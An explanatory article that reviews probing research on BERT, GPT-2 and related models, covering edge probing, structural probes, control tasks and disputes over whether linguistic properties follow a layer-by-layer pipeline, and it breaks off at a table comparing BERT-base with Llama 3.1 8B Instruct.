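# Do probing results from BERT and GPT-2 hold for modern, post-trained language models?

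## What is probing, and what did it find in BERT and GPT-2?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It computes long lists of numbers from its input to make each prediction, and no engineer decides in advance what those numbers represent. Probing is a way to find out what information they contain. A researcher records the numbers a trained model computes for many sentences, then trains a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from them, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe does well on sentences it was not trained on, the numbers encode that property in some form.

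The best-known probing results date from 2018 to 2022 and concern BERT, which Google released in 2018, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and their close relatives. They suggested that models represent grammar in their earlier layers and meaning in their later ones. Today's chat models are far larger than BERT, mostly read text in only one direction, and go through long further training that BERT never had, so it is not obvious whether the same pattern holds for them.

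### One vector per token per layer

BERT, GPT-2 and nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table it learned during training. At this point, "bank" has the same vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial bank. Each layer then updates the vectors in two steps. The attention step scores how relevant the other tokens are to each token and uses those scores to mix in information from them. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) gives the example of a nearby "river" changing the vector for "bank". The feed-forward step then processes each position separately. Each step adds its output to the existing vector. The running total at a token's position is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the token's state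 at that layer.

BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard BERT models, has 12 layers and represents each token at each layer as a vector of 768 numbers. A ten-token sentence therefore yields 130 vectors, counting the looked-up ones as layer 0, and probing studies use these vectors as their data. BERT-large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

BERT is an encoder whose attention runs in both directions, so each word's state can reflect the whole sentence. GPT-2 is a decoder, in which a word's state can reflect only that word and the ones before it. *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy et al., 2022) illustrates the difference with a sentence that begins "I watched her duck". The next words might be "quack" or "under the table", and they show whether "duck" is a bird or a movement. BERT can use them to represent the correct meaning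 in the state of "duck" itself, but GPT-2 can't revise that state, so any correction has to go into the states of later words.

The two models also train on different tasks. BERT learned to fill in randomly hidden words and to predict whether one sentence followed another in the original text, using a corpus of 3.3 billion words. GPT-2 learned to predict the next token in text from 8 million web pages. In both cases, the model makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that govern its computations) to reduce it. This process is called pretraining, and it produces a base model.

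### What comes after pretraining

A GPT-style base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in several stages.

Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. Preference training follows, using pairs of responses in which people, or another model, preferred one. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network learns to predict these preferences and scores the model's new responses, and the model is trained to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs, without a second network. The last stage is commonly reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as using a program to check whether a mathematical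 answer matches the expected answer or whether a piece of code passes its tests. Developers also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. The assistant that a developer releases is an instruction-tuned model.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a typical sequence of pretraining, a second round of pretraining called midtraining, an extension to long inputs, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Some of the training data can come from other developers' models. For 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs, a large Qwen3 model wrote the preferred answers and a very small one wrote the rejected answers, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Some developers depart from the usual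 sequence. DeepSeek, for example, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

Post-training used to take far less computation than pretraining. For InstructGPT, the 2022 assistant version of GPT-3, Türkoğlu cites 4.9 units of computation for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, which together are less than 2% of the 3,640 units for pretraining. Those figures predate reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They also don't measure how much post-training changes a model's states, since a small amount of computation could change them a lot or hardly at all.

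### The probe itself

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard definition of a probe. A probe is a classifier $g$ that maps $f_\ell(x)$, the state a model computes for input $x$ at layer $\ell$, to a property $z$, such as a part of speech. The researcher trains $g$ on labelled examples without changing the model.

In the simplest case the probe is linear. With a state $h$ of $d$ numbers and two classes, it computes a weighted sum

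$$s(h) = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

and answers "verb" if the sum is above zero and "noun" if it is below. Training consists of finding weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that get the labelled examples right. With more than two classes, each class has its own weights and the highest sum wins.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's states had only two coordinates, and that training arrived at the weights $w = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$:

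| Word | State | Sum | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 2) | 1 − 2 = −1 | noun |
| table | (4, 6) | 4 − 6 = −2 | noun |
| eat | (3, 1) | 3 − 1 = 2 | verb |
| sing | (6, 5) | 6 − 5 = 1 | verb |

Neither coordinate alone separates the classes, because "table" falls between "eat" and "sing" on the first and "dog" falls between them on the second. The weighted sum classifies all four words correctly. We can picture $w$ as a direction in the space of states along which words run from noun-like to verb-like. A real test would use words the probe wasn't trained on.

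If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable from that layer. A high score doesn't show whether the model uses the information, because the probe only reads the model's vectors and doesn't test what the model does with them. A probe can also be a small neural network, which may recover patterns that a weighted sum would miss but may also compute part of the answer itself. Scores need to be compared with a baseline. Common baselines are a classifier that always gives the most frequent answer, a probe on the layer-0 vectors, and a probe on a copy of the model with random weights.

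### Eight tasks and a sequence of layers

In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) put a range of linguistic tasks into one format, which they named edge probing. The probe receives the model's states for one or two stretches of a sentence and predicts a label. It receives nothing else from the sentence, so any information it has about the surrounding words must come from those states. The probe is a small two-layer network rather than a weighted sum. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and account for both wrong and missed labels. The word-only column comes from layer 0 of BERT-large, and the GPT column comes from the first GPT, which is a decoder like its successor, GPT-2.

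| Task | Example and correct label | Words only | GPT | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | "brand" in "a global brand": noun | 88.1 | 95.0 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | "is a global brand": verb phrase | 69.0 | 84.6 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | "Atmosphere" and "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun": subject | 80.2 | 94.1 | 95.4 |
| Named entities | "Disney": organisation | 91.8 | 92.5 | 96.5 |
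| Semantic roles | "Mary" in "Mary pushed John": the one who pushes | 76.5 | 89.7 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | "Disney" and a later "it": same thing | 75.7 | 86.3 | 91.4 |
| Semantic proto-roles | "Mary" in "Mary pushed John": aware of the act | 79.6 | 83.1 | 85.8 |
| Relations | "Mary" and "work" in "Mary is walking to work": a thing and its destination | 56.2 | 81.0 | 82.4 |

Tenney, Xia and colleagues concluded that context helps mostly with syntax (how words combine into phrases and sentences) and less with meaning. The BERT-large results only partly support this. Proto-roles gain just 6 points over the word-only baseline, but coreference gains about as much as dependencies do. GPT, a decoder with the same number of layers as BERT-base, scores only about 2 points lower on average over the suite.

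The more famous result came the same year, when Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used these eight tasks to find where in BERT the information is located. Their paper was titled *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, after the chain of separate programs in older language-processing systems, which first tagged words, then parsed sentences, then worked out who did what to whom. They froze BERT's weights so that training the probe could not change BERT's internal states, and located the information for each task in two ways.

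Their first measure lets the probe see all layers at once, blended. For token $i$ the input to the probe is

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell \, h_i^{(\ell)}$$

where $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the token's state at layer $\ell$, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\gamma$ is an overall scale. The scalar mixing weights $s_\ell$ are positive and add up to 1. The probe learns them along with everything else, separately for each task, so a large $s_\ell$ suggests that layer $\ell$ was useful. The centre of gravity sums up the weights in one number:

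$$E_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\ell$$

In a model with four layers, weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on layers 0 to 4 give a centre of 2. Five equal weights of 0.2 also give 2, even though the information is not concentrated in any layer. The paper therefore also reports how far each task's weights depart from an even spread.

The second measure, cumulative scoring, uses a series of probes. The first sees only layer 0, the next sees layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full model. Write $\Delta_\ell$ for the gain in score when layer $\ell$ joins. The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by the gains:

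$$E_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

In the same four-layer model, with invented scores, the probes reach 60 on a tagging task with layer 0 alone, then 70, 85, 90 and 90 as layers are added. The gains are 10, 15, 5 and 0, so the expected layer is (1×10 + 2×15 + 3×5 + 4×0) / 30 = 55/30, or about 1.8. On a coreference task, the scores are 50, 52, 58, 70 and 80. The gains are 2, 6, 12 and 10, and the expected layer is 90/30 = 3, so coreference comes later on this measure. The formula leaves out everything the probe already gets right at layer 0, which can be most of a task. In BERT-base, 89% of part-of-speech tags are correct from the looked-up vectors alone, so the expected layer for parts of speech describes only the harder tags that remain.

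Five tasks came in the same order on both measures: parts of speech first, then constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base and BERT-large agreed on the general order, and each task tended to appear at the same relative depth (its layer as a fraction of the total) in both. The other three tasks fit less well. The abstract lists named entities between parsing and semantic roles, but many entity examples were already solved at layer 1, with a long tail of others solved at later layers. Proto-roles and relations had nearly even mixing weights and improved gradually across almost the whole network, so assigning them to a particular layer makes little sense.

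The two measures also disagreed about absolute position. In BERT-large, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney, Das and Pavlick suggest that shallow cues settle many cases in early layers, while harder cases are resolved later. The finding is therefore that tasks follow an order on average, not that each is solved at a specific layer. Individual sentences can depart from that order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first label Toronto as a place. Once Toronto's role as the thing that got "smoked" is decodable, the label changes to an organisation, the sports team. Here the model settled Toronto's semantic role before its entity type, which is a simpler decision, and apparently used the role to correct the type.

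### Sentences and trees

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They probed each layer of BERT-base separately with ten sentence-level tasks, using the state of the marker token that begins every BERT input. Two tasks tested surface properties (sentence length and whether the sentence contains a given word), three tested syntax (for example, whether two neighbouring words have been swapped), and five tested what they classed as semantics (for example, whether the main verb is in the past tense). They concluded that BERT represents surface features in its bottom layers, syntactic features in the middle and semantic features at the top.

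The pattern is clearest for surface information. A probe recovers sentence length with 96% accuracy at layer 3 but only 70% at layer 12, where an untrained BERT does 21 points better. Training seems to have replaced this information with something else. The syntactic and semantic tasks are less distinct from each other. The syntactic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9, and the semantic ones at 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12. Accuracy on tense rises only from 87.6% at layer 4 to 90.0% at layer 9, then stays there. The only semantic task that peaks at layer 12, the top layer, is detecting a randomly replaced noun or verb.

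Another test in the same paper used the probe to predict whether a hidden verb should be singular or plural. With no other noun between subject and verb, every layer scored at least 90%. With four nouns of the wrong number between them, the score was 20% at layer 1 and peaked at 49% at layer 9, so long-distance agreement needs deeper layers.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole parse trees, a more ambitious target than labels. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt's explainer, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". Although "store" is next to "was" in the text, it is four links away in the tree. "Chef" is only one link from "was", since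 it is the chef who has no food.

Their hypothesis was that distances between BERT's states mirror distances in the tree, after a suitable linear map. Such a map is a matrix $B$, and the distance it defines between words $i$ and $j$ is

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

The probe computes the squared distance between two words by subtracting one state from the other, multiplying the difference by $B$, and adding up the squares of the result. Training adjusts $B$, a single matrix for all sentences, until these squared distances are as close as possible to the tree distances in a hand-parsed corpus. The predicted tree for a new sentence is the set of links that connects all its words with the smallest total distance.

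The probe recovered 82.5% of the correct links at layer 15 of BERT-large and 79.8% at layer 7 of BERT-base, both about three fifths of the way up the network. Linking each word to its neighbour recovers 48.9%. A harder baseline, which passes word vectors through a random, untrained network, recovers 59.8%, so the probe was not just learning to parse from whatever it received. Accuracy stopped improving once the map had more than 64 or 128 dimensions, which suggests that the tree takes up a small part of the state. This is perhaps the most striking of the early results, because BERT never saw a parse tree in training and the claim about geometry is so specific.

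### GPT-2

Trees should be harder for a decoder to represent, since it computes each word's state without seeing the words that follow. Eisape and colleagues ran the structural probe on GPT-2 and found that it scored almost as well as encoders of similar size. For GPT-2 XL, the largest version, the correlation between predicted and true tree distances was 0.85, the same as for BERT-base. They also tracked how the trees change as words are added. After "even though the band left the party", the probe attaches "party" to "left". If the next word is "went", "party" must be its subject. The state of "went" then falls between the states of "left" and "party", which corrects the tree without changing the earlier states. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) closely reproduced the GPT-2 scores.

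The main source on the order of tasks is *Probing via Prompting* by Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), who ran five of the edge-probing tasks on the smallest GPT-2. With the same kind of probe as in the BERT work, the order was parts of speech, constituents, semantic roles, entities, and coreference, which is close to BERT's. With two other methods, the order was not close to BERT's. This discrepancy is one of several reasons for later doubts about the order in BERT as well.

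The survey *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020) reported that the middle layers are the most syntactic in both BERT and GPT-2. *Decoding Probing* (2024) trained probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and found that in GPT-2 XL this information builds up over the first third of the layers, then declines slightly. The two findings are compatible because recovering a syntax tree and noticing an error are different tasks, and the layers that appear most syntactic can depend on which task the probe measures.

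### How much rests on BERT

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) systematically reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models up to July 2025, with 3,074 separate results. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. The four most studied models, which are GPT-2 and the most popular models in the BERT family, account for 62%. Of the studies, 59% cover only encoders, 28% cover only decoders, and 13% compare the two. English is the only language studied in 69% of the articles.

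The literature is large, but it is narrower evidence about transformers in general than its size suggests, since even a hundred papers on BERT are mostly evidence about one model. The most important limitation is that few studies compare encoders and decoders directly. Separate studies of each usually also differ in data, tasks and probe, so a reader cannot tell which difference produced which result. The review also records a decline in probing as interest in decoders grew, with 27 probing studies of encoders in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

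### Six claims that might carry over

Saying that the BERT results hold for a newer model can mean any of the following claims, which need different evidence. The second claim implies the first, but most of the others can be true or false independently.

1. *The information is decodable.* Some probe, of whatever form, recovers the property from the new model's states better than from the words alone. In the review, 85% of 147 probing studies reported success of this sort for syntax, so it would be surprising if a capable modern model failed.

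2. *It is linearly decodable.* A weighted sum is enough. The edge-probing results do not establish this even for BERT, since their probe was a small neural network. The structural probe does support a linear claim, for tree distance.

3. *It has the same layer profile.* The curve of the probe's score from the first layer to the last has the same shape, and peaks at the same relative depth. A property can be decodable in two models and peak early in one and late in the other.

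4. *Several properties come in the same order.* This is the pipeline claim. It can survive a change of profile, for instance if every curve moves up the network by the same amount.

5. *The model uses it.* Changing or removing the information changes what the model predicts. No probe score can show this; somebody has to intervene. Eisape and colleagues did, and steered GPT-2's behaviour by editing its states with the help of their probes. Li and colleagues removed the parts of GPT-2 that each task relied on and found that the most accurately decoded property, part of speech, was not the one whose loss hurt prediction most. By Graichen and colleagues' count, only 19% of studies use interventions at all.

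6. *It lies along the same direction.* The weights of a probe trained on one model work, unchanged, on the states of another. Between BERT-base and BERT-large the idea does not even make sense without some translation, as their states differ in length. Between a base model and its own post-trained version it does, and it is a stricter test than training a fresh probe. If post-training swapped the two coordinates in the four-word example above, a new probe would again label every word correctly, and the old one would get all four wrong.

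## How firm were those findings in the first place?

Tenney and colleagues described their study of BERT's layers as exploratory. They examined a single encoder and left open whether other models would show the same trends. The order they found also held only on average, and their probe already got most part-of-speech tags right at layer 0. That early success points to a general problem with probing. If the word alone is usually enough to predict its tag, a probe can score well by memorising which words take which tags, without using anything the model has computed about the sentence.

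### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this memorising. They train the same kind of probe again on a control task, an artificial task that a probe can solve only by memorising words. For parts of speech, the procedure has four steps:

1. Give every distinct word in the corpus one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. "Dog" might draw "adverb".
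2. Relabel the corpus with these tags. Every "dog" is now an adverb, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a new probe on the same states with the new labels, and measure its accuracy on new sentences.
4. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to identify each word from its state and memorise that word's tag. If it can do this well, much of its score on the real task could also come from memorisation.

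Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT and is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. These are their results for its first layer, in per cent:

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech, neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech, neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
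| Dependency links, neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The larger network gets 97.3% of the real tags right, but it also gets 92.8% of the random tags right. The difference, called selectivity, is only 4.5 points, so the network's high accuracy on the real tags is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech than it may appear. The linear probe is almost exactly as accurate on the real tags and much worse on the random ones, so its selectivity is higher. For dependency links, the control task attaches every occurrence of a given word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The network learned these arbitrary links slightly better than the real ones.

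When a probe has low selectivity, its accuracy alone doesn't show how much the probe learned by itself and how much it read from the model. The information may still be in the model. The edge-probing studies of BERT used neural-network probes, so this problem affects their raw scores. It affects their gains over layer 0 less, because a probe that only memorises words can already do so from the layer-0 vectors.

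The same problem affects comparisons between layers. A linear probe tags parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), and earlier studies had concluded that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity is higher at the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe does better on the first layer because word identity is easier to read off close to the input. If so, probe accuracy may peak at a particular layer partly because words are easiest to identify there.

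Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, measured selectivity on BERT itself. Their linear probe took the output of all of BERT-base's layers as input, which came to 9,984 numbers per word. It tagged parts of speech with 96.0% accuracy and a selectivity of 14.5. For semantic tags, which mark words as categories such as locations or events, accuracy was 92.1% and selectivity only 5.8. They then kept the 400 most useful numbers for each task and trained the probe again. Accuracy barely changed, but selectivity rose to 31.7 for parts of speech and 27.2 for semantic tags. BERT was the same in both cases, so the low selectivity came from the size of the probe's input.

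Selectivity has problems of its own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that control tasks remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task gives it a single tag. The best solution is therefore a lookup table, which is not a good model of real tagging. Li and colleagues also found that a neural-network probe scored 69.6% on a control task with GPT-2's states, but 45.7% with the states of a copy with randomly reset weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model as well as the probe, which makes selectivity hard to compare across models. Researchers still use selectivity as a check, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

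### Testing the layer order again

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) challenged the pipeline claim most directly in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* They first checked the order that Jawahar and colleagues had reported (surface, syntax, semantics) against that study's own numbers, using Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

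Surface information peaks in lower layers than the rest, but syntax and semantics are hard to tell apart by depth. Across all ten tasks, τ between a task's level (surface, syntactic or semantic) and its peak layer was 0.596, a moderate correlation. Without the two surface tasks, it was only 0.269. Pairing each of the three syntactic tasks with each of the five semantic tasks gives 15 pairs. The semantic task peaks later in eight of them, earlier in three, and in the same layer in four. The labels are also debatable. Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that tense and subject number, which Jawahar and colleagues counted as semantics, are arguably grammar.

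The outcome was mixed for the results of Tenney, Das and Pavlick. Over all eight tasks, the expected layer correlated very strongly with the order of the classical pipeline (r = 0.93), but the centre of gravity of the mixing weights correlated only weakly (r = 0.32). It is a little unfair to judge the original paper by the weak correlation, because the paper had claimed an order on both measures for only five of the tasks.

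The objection to the expected layer is more serious. This measure averages the layers at which a probe's score improves, weighted by the size of each improvement, so a long tail of small improvements raises it even if most of the improvement comes early. In an invented four-layer example, a task that gains 8, 2, 0 and 0 points has an expected layer of 1.2, while one that gains 6, 2, 1 and 1 has an expected layer of 1.7, although both gain most in layer 1. Similarly, all eight tasks in BERT-large have their largest gain in the first four layers, six of them in layer 1. Gains on the semantic tasks are also the most spread out, so either a later position or a wider spread could explain their higher expected layers. Niu and colleagues argue that the data fit a second description equally well, in which surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through the whole network and semantic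 information is the most evenly distributed. They therefore say that the pipeline "lacks conclusive empirical support", which is a weaker claim than calling it false.

### What GridLoc adds

Niu and colleagues also built a new probe, GridLoc, and ran it on BERT-base with the ten tasks used by Jawahar and colleagues. GridLoc computes new weights for each sentence, whereas the earlier mixing weights were the same for every sentence. Within each layer, a small recurrent network assigns a weight to every token, and GridLoc adds the weighted states into one vector for that layer. A second set of weights then combines the layer vectors into one, and a classifier predicts the label from it. The weights indicate which tokens and layers the probe relied on.

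They trained the probe with 20 random seeds (the starting values for its weights) and recorded its result after each of 30 rounds of training, giving 600 results per task. The layer order was weaker than before, with τ at 0.503 for all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks.

The layer with the highest weight also varied a great deal. For tense, its position had a standard deviation of 2.4 layers across sentences in a 12-layer model. For detecting swapped words, it was often layer 12 with one seed but not with another. In one run on detecting replaced words, the weights didn't settle until about the fifteenth round.

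Token positions were much more stable. In nine of the ten tasks, the probe mostly relied on the same token in every layer, and that token made linguistic sense: the verb for tense, the subject noun for the subject's number, the conjunction for detecting swapped clauses. The exception was parse-tree depth, for which the probe relied on prepositions mainly in low layers (3.2 on average) and on nouns in middle ones (7.3). The classical pipeline treats parts of speech as a single level, but here they mattered in different layers.

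GridLoc does not settle the question either. Like Tenney and colleagues, it treats a learned weight as a sign of importance, and that assumption is controversial. If several layers contain the same information, a probe can do equally well with any of them, and which layer gets the most weight may depend on the random seed. Unstable weights would then reflect redundancy in BERT, and the information could still first appear in a definite order.

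### BERT in other languages

de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the layer study in Dutch. They compared BERTje, a Dutch BERT, with multilingual BERT, which learned from Wikipedia in 104 languages, on parts of speech, dependencies, named entities and coreference. Both models showed roughly the order reported for English, but the mixing weights peaked in earlier layers in multilingual BERT than in BERTje on every task. Even for parts of speech, the highest scores and weights fell in layers 5 to 9, which is not especially early in a 12-layer model.

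They then looked at individual parts of speech, with a separate probe for each layer of each model. All 26 probes tagged the same 85% of the test words correctly, so the analysis covers the remaining 1,720, which at least one probe got wrong. Performance on closed classes such as pronouns and determiners improved over the first six layers and then stayed level. Performance on verbs kept improving for longer than performance on nouns, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers. Some words were tagged correctly, then incorrectly, then correctly again as the layers progressed. In one example, the Dutch word "maar" ("but") is a conjunction, and BERTje's probes mistook it for an adverb only at layers 4, 5 and 10. A single peak for part-of-speech tagging is an average that hides these differences.

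Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, tested seven BERT models, each trained on a different language: Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. They argued that the layer with the highest score is the wrong place to look, because a model can pass information upward long after computing it. In a pipeline, a step belongs where its information first appears. They therefore measured what each layer adds to the one before:

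$$\text{gain}_\ell = \text{Acc}([h^{(\ell)}; h^{(\ell-1)}]) - \text{Acc}(h^{(\ell-1)})$$

The first term is the accuracy of a probe given both layers, and the second is the accuracy of a probe given only the lower layer.

They applied this to two pairs of tasks in which one task should clearly come later. In the first pair, tagging words that don't have their usual part of speech should come after tagging words that do. In the second, finding the parent of a word's parent should come after finding the word's parent, which is the word it depends on in the tree. Ordinary accuracy peaked later for unusual tags than for usual ones in all seven models, at layer 6.1 on average against 3.6. But the largest gain came earlier for unusual tags, at layer 1.3 against 2.1. The tree tasks followed the expected order on average, though not in every model. The first three layers supplied 67% of the total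 gain for parents and 61% for grandparents.

The models also differed widely, with accuracy on unusual tags peaking at layer 11 in German BERT but at layer 4 in Finnish BERT. Kunz and Kuhlmann don't attribute this to the languages, because the models also differed in training data and other details. The cause hardly matters for the pipeline claim, because these were all 12-layer BERT models and they still did not share a stable layer profile.

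### BERT's contemporaries

XLNet and ELECTRA date from the same period as BERT but were trained differently. XLNet predicts the words of a sentence one at a time in shuffled order. ELECTRA learns to tell which words in a sentence a smaller network has replaced. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) compared the 12-layer versions of all three models on five edge-probing tasks.

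Fayyaz and colleagues showed that mixing weights can be misleading. In XLNet, the layer-0 vectors are much shorter than those of other layers, so a probe needs a larger weight just to give them the same influence. An earlier study concluded from a large weight that XLNet relies heavily on layer 0 for coreference, but Fayyaz and colleagues think the length of the vectors may explain this result. BERT's vectors are more similar in length across layers, so the problem is smaller, though the researchers warn that even minor differences could matter.

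They used minimum description length instead, which measures how many bits it takes to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the model's states. With $N$ examples and $K$ possible labels, sending the labels directly takes $N \log_2 K$ bits. A good probe predicts most of them, so only the corrections cost anything. In practice the probe trains on growing portions of the data, and the cost of each new portion is added to the total. A property that the probe can learn from few examples is therefore cheap. The score is the compression

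$$c = \frac{N \log_2 K}{\text{description length}}$$

and a value of 1 means that the states are no help. There are 49 dependency labels, which cost 5.6 bits each without a probe. BERT's best layer reaches a compression of 15.25, or about 0.37 bits per label. These are the layers with the highest compression:

| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Named entities | 9 | 4 | 6 |
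| Semantic roles | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Coreference | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Relations | 9 | 10 | 8 |

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that, compared with BERT, XLNet concentrates linguistic information in earlier layers and ELECTRA in deeper ones. The peak layers only partly support this, since ELECTRA peaks earlier than BERT on two tasks. Their conclusion rests on the centre of gravity of the compression scores across layers, which differs only slightly between models. For dependencies, it is about 6.1 in XLNet, 6.5 in BERT and 6.7 in ELECTRA. The shapes of the curves differ more clearly. On coreference, XLNet has reached 98% of its best compression by layer 4, compared with 78% for BERT and 61% for ELECTRA.

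Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the training task explains the difference. BERT and XLNet are trained to predict specific words from their top-layer states, which may displace more abstract information from those states, while ELECTRA is trained to detect whether each word fits its context. This is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training task.

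In the table, semantic roles peak before dependencies in all three models, including BERT. Tenney and colleagues reported the reverse order. The gap in BERT is only one layer and the curves are fairly flat there, so this is weak evidence for the opposite order, but it shows how easily a change of measure can swap two neighbouring tasks.

Durrani and colleagues found a different contrast between models when they traced the neurons most useful for each task back to their layers. In XLNet, ELMo and a transformer version of ELMo, these neurons came mainly from a few layers, which were generally lower for word-level tasks than for syntax. BERT, the model behind the pipeline claim, fitted that claim least well on this test because its most useful neurons came from every layer.

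Probing results can differ even between close relatives of BERT, for reasons unrelated to depth. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) compared BERT with two variants, RoBERTa and ALBERT. RoBERTa was much worse than the others at detecting swapped clauses when the probe read the marker token at the start of the sentence, but it was the best when the probe read the average of all tokens. The paper's explanation is that RoBERTa has no sentence-level training task, so nothing in its training makes the marker summarise the sentence. A reader who saw only the first result would have wrongly concluded that RoBERTa lacked the information.

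### Three orders for GPT-2

Li and colleagues' neural-network probe gave a BERT-like order for GPT-2, but two other methods gave different orders. One was prompting, in which GPT-2 itself produces the label after a learned prefix. To find which layers held the information, they removed a third of GPT-2's 144 attention heads (the units that carry out the attention step), choosing which to keep so as to preserve accuracy, and counted the heads left in each layer. From lowest layer to highest, the order was semantic roles, coreference, constituents, entities and parts of speech, which is supposedly the most basic task. The other method, a linear probe also combined with head counts, placed semantic roles, constituents and coreference in lower layers than parts of speech.

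The two unusual orders both came from counting attention heads, and the familiar one came from mixing weights. These methods measure different things, since a layer can hold information that heads in other layers computed. So the study neither rules out the BERT-like order for GPT-2 nor gives a reason to prefer it. Li and colleagues concluded that the properties might not follow the progression described in earlier work, and advised against relying on a single method.

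### Which claims were left to carry over

Their evidence that GPT-2 encodes the properties at all is much stronger. These are the accuracies of the neural-network probe, in per cent:

| Task | Trained GPT-2 | Random weights | Always the most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 94.0 | 47.9 | 12.6 |
| Constituents | 82.1 | 45.2 | 35.7 |
| Named entities | 88.4 | 35.9 | 15.9 |
| Semantic roles | 84.1 | 53.1 | 33.4 |
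| Coreference | 87.1 | 78.3 | 78.3 |

Training makes a large difference on four tasks and a smaller one on coreference, where always giving the most frequent answer already works well. But a random copy is an easy baseline to beat because it also lacks the trained word vectors. For ELMo, Hewitt and Liang used a harder baseline, which passed trained word vectors through an untrained network. For parts of speech, a linear probe scored 96.3% on this baseline and 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, a gain of less than a point. For dependency links, a comparably simple probe rose from 79.9% to 89.7%. The case for decodable information is therefore strongest for relations between words, which word vectors alone can't supply.

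Before anyone tested a modern chat model, the distinction between surface information and everything else had held up reasonably well in BERT, but the finer order, with syntax before semantics and each task at its own depth, was already in dispute. If a newer model shows a different order, the cause may be the choice of probe or measure, as it was in GPT-2, so a fair comparison has to use the same method on both models.

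## What makes BERT and a modern chat model hard to compare?

BERT and a current assistant differ in almost every way, so running the same probe on both isn't enough for a fair comparison. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small assistant that Meta released in 2024, is a typical case. Most of the figures below come from Li and Subramani (2025), who probed 25 models from both generations in *Model Internal Sleuthing*.

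| | BERT-base | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Context at each word | both sides | preceding words only |
| Pretraining task | fill in hidden words, predict whether one sentence followed another | predict the next token |
| Parameters | 110 million | 8 billion |
| Layers | 12 | 32 |
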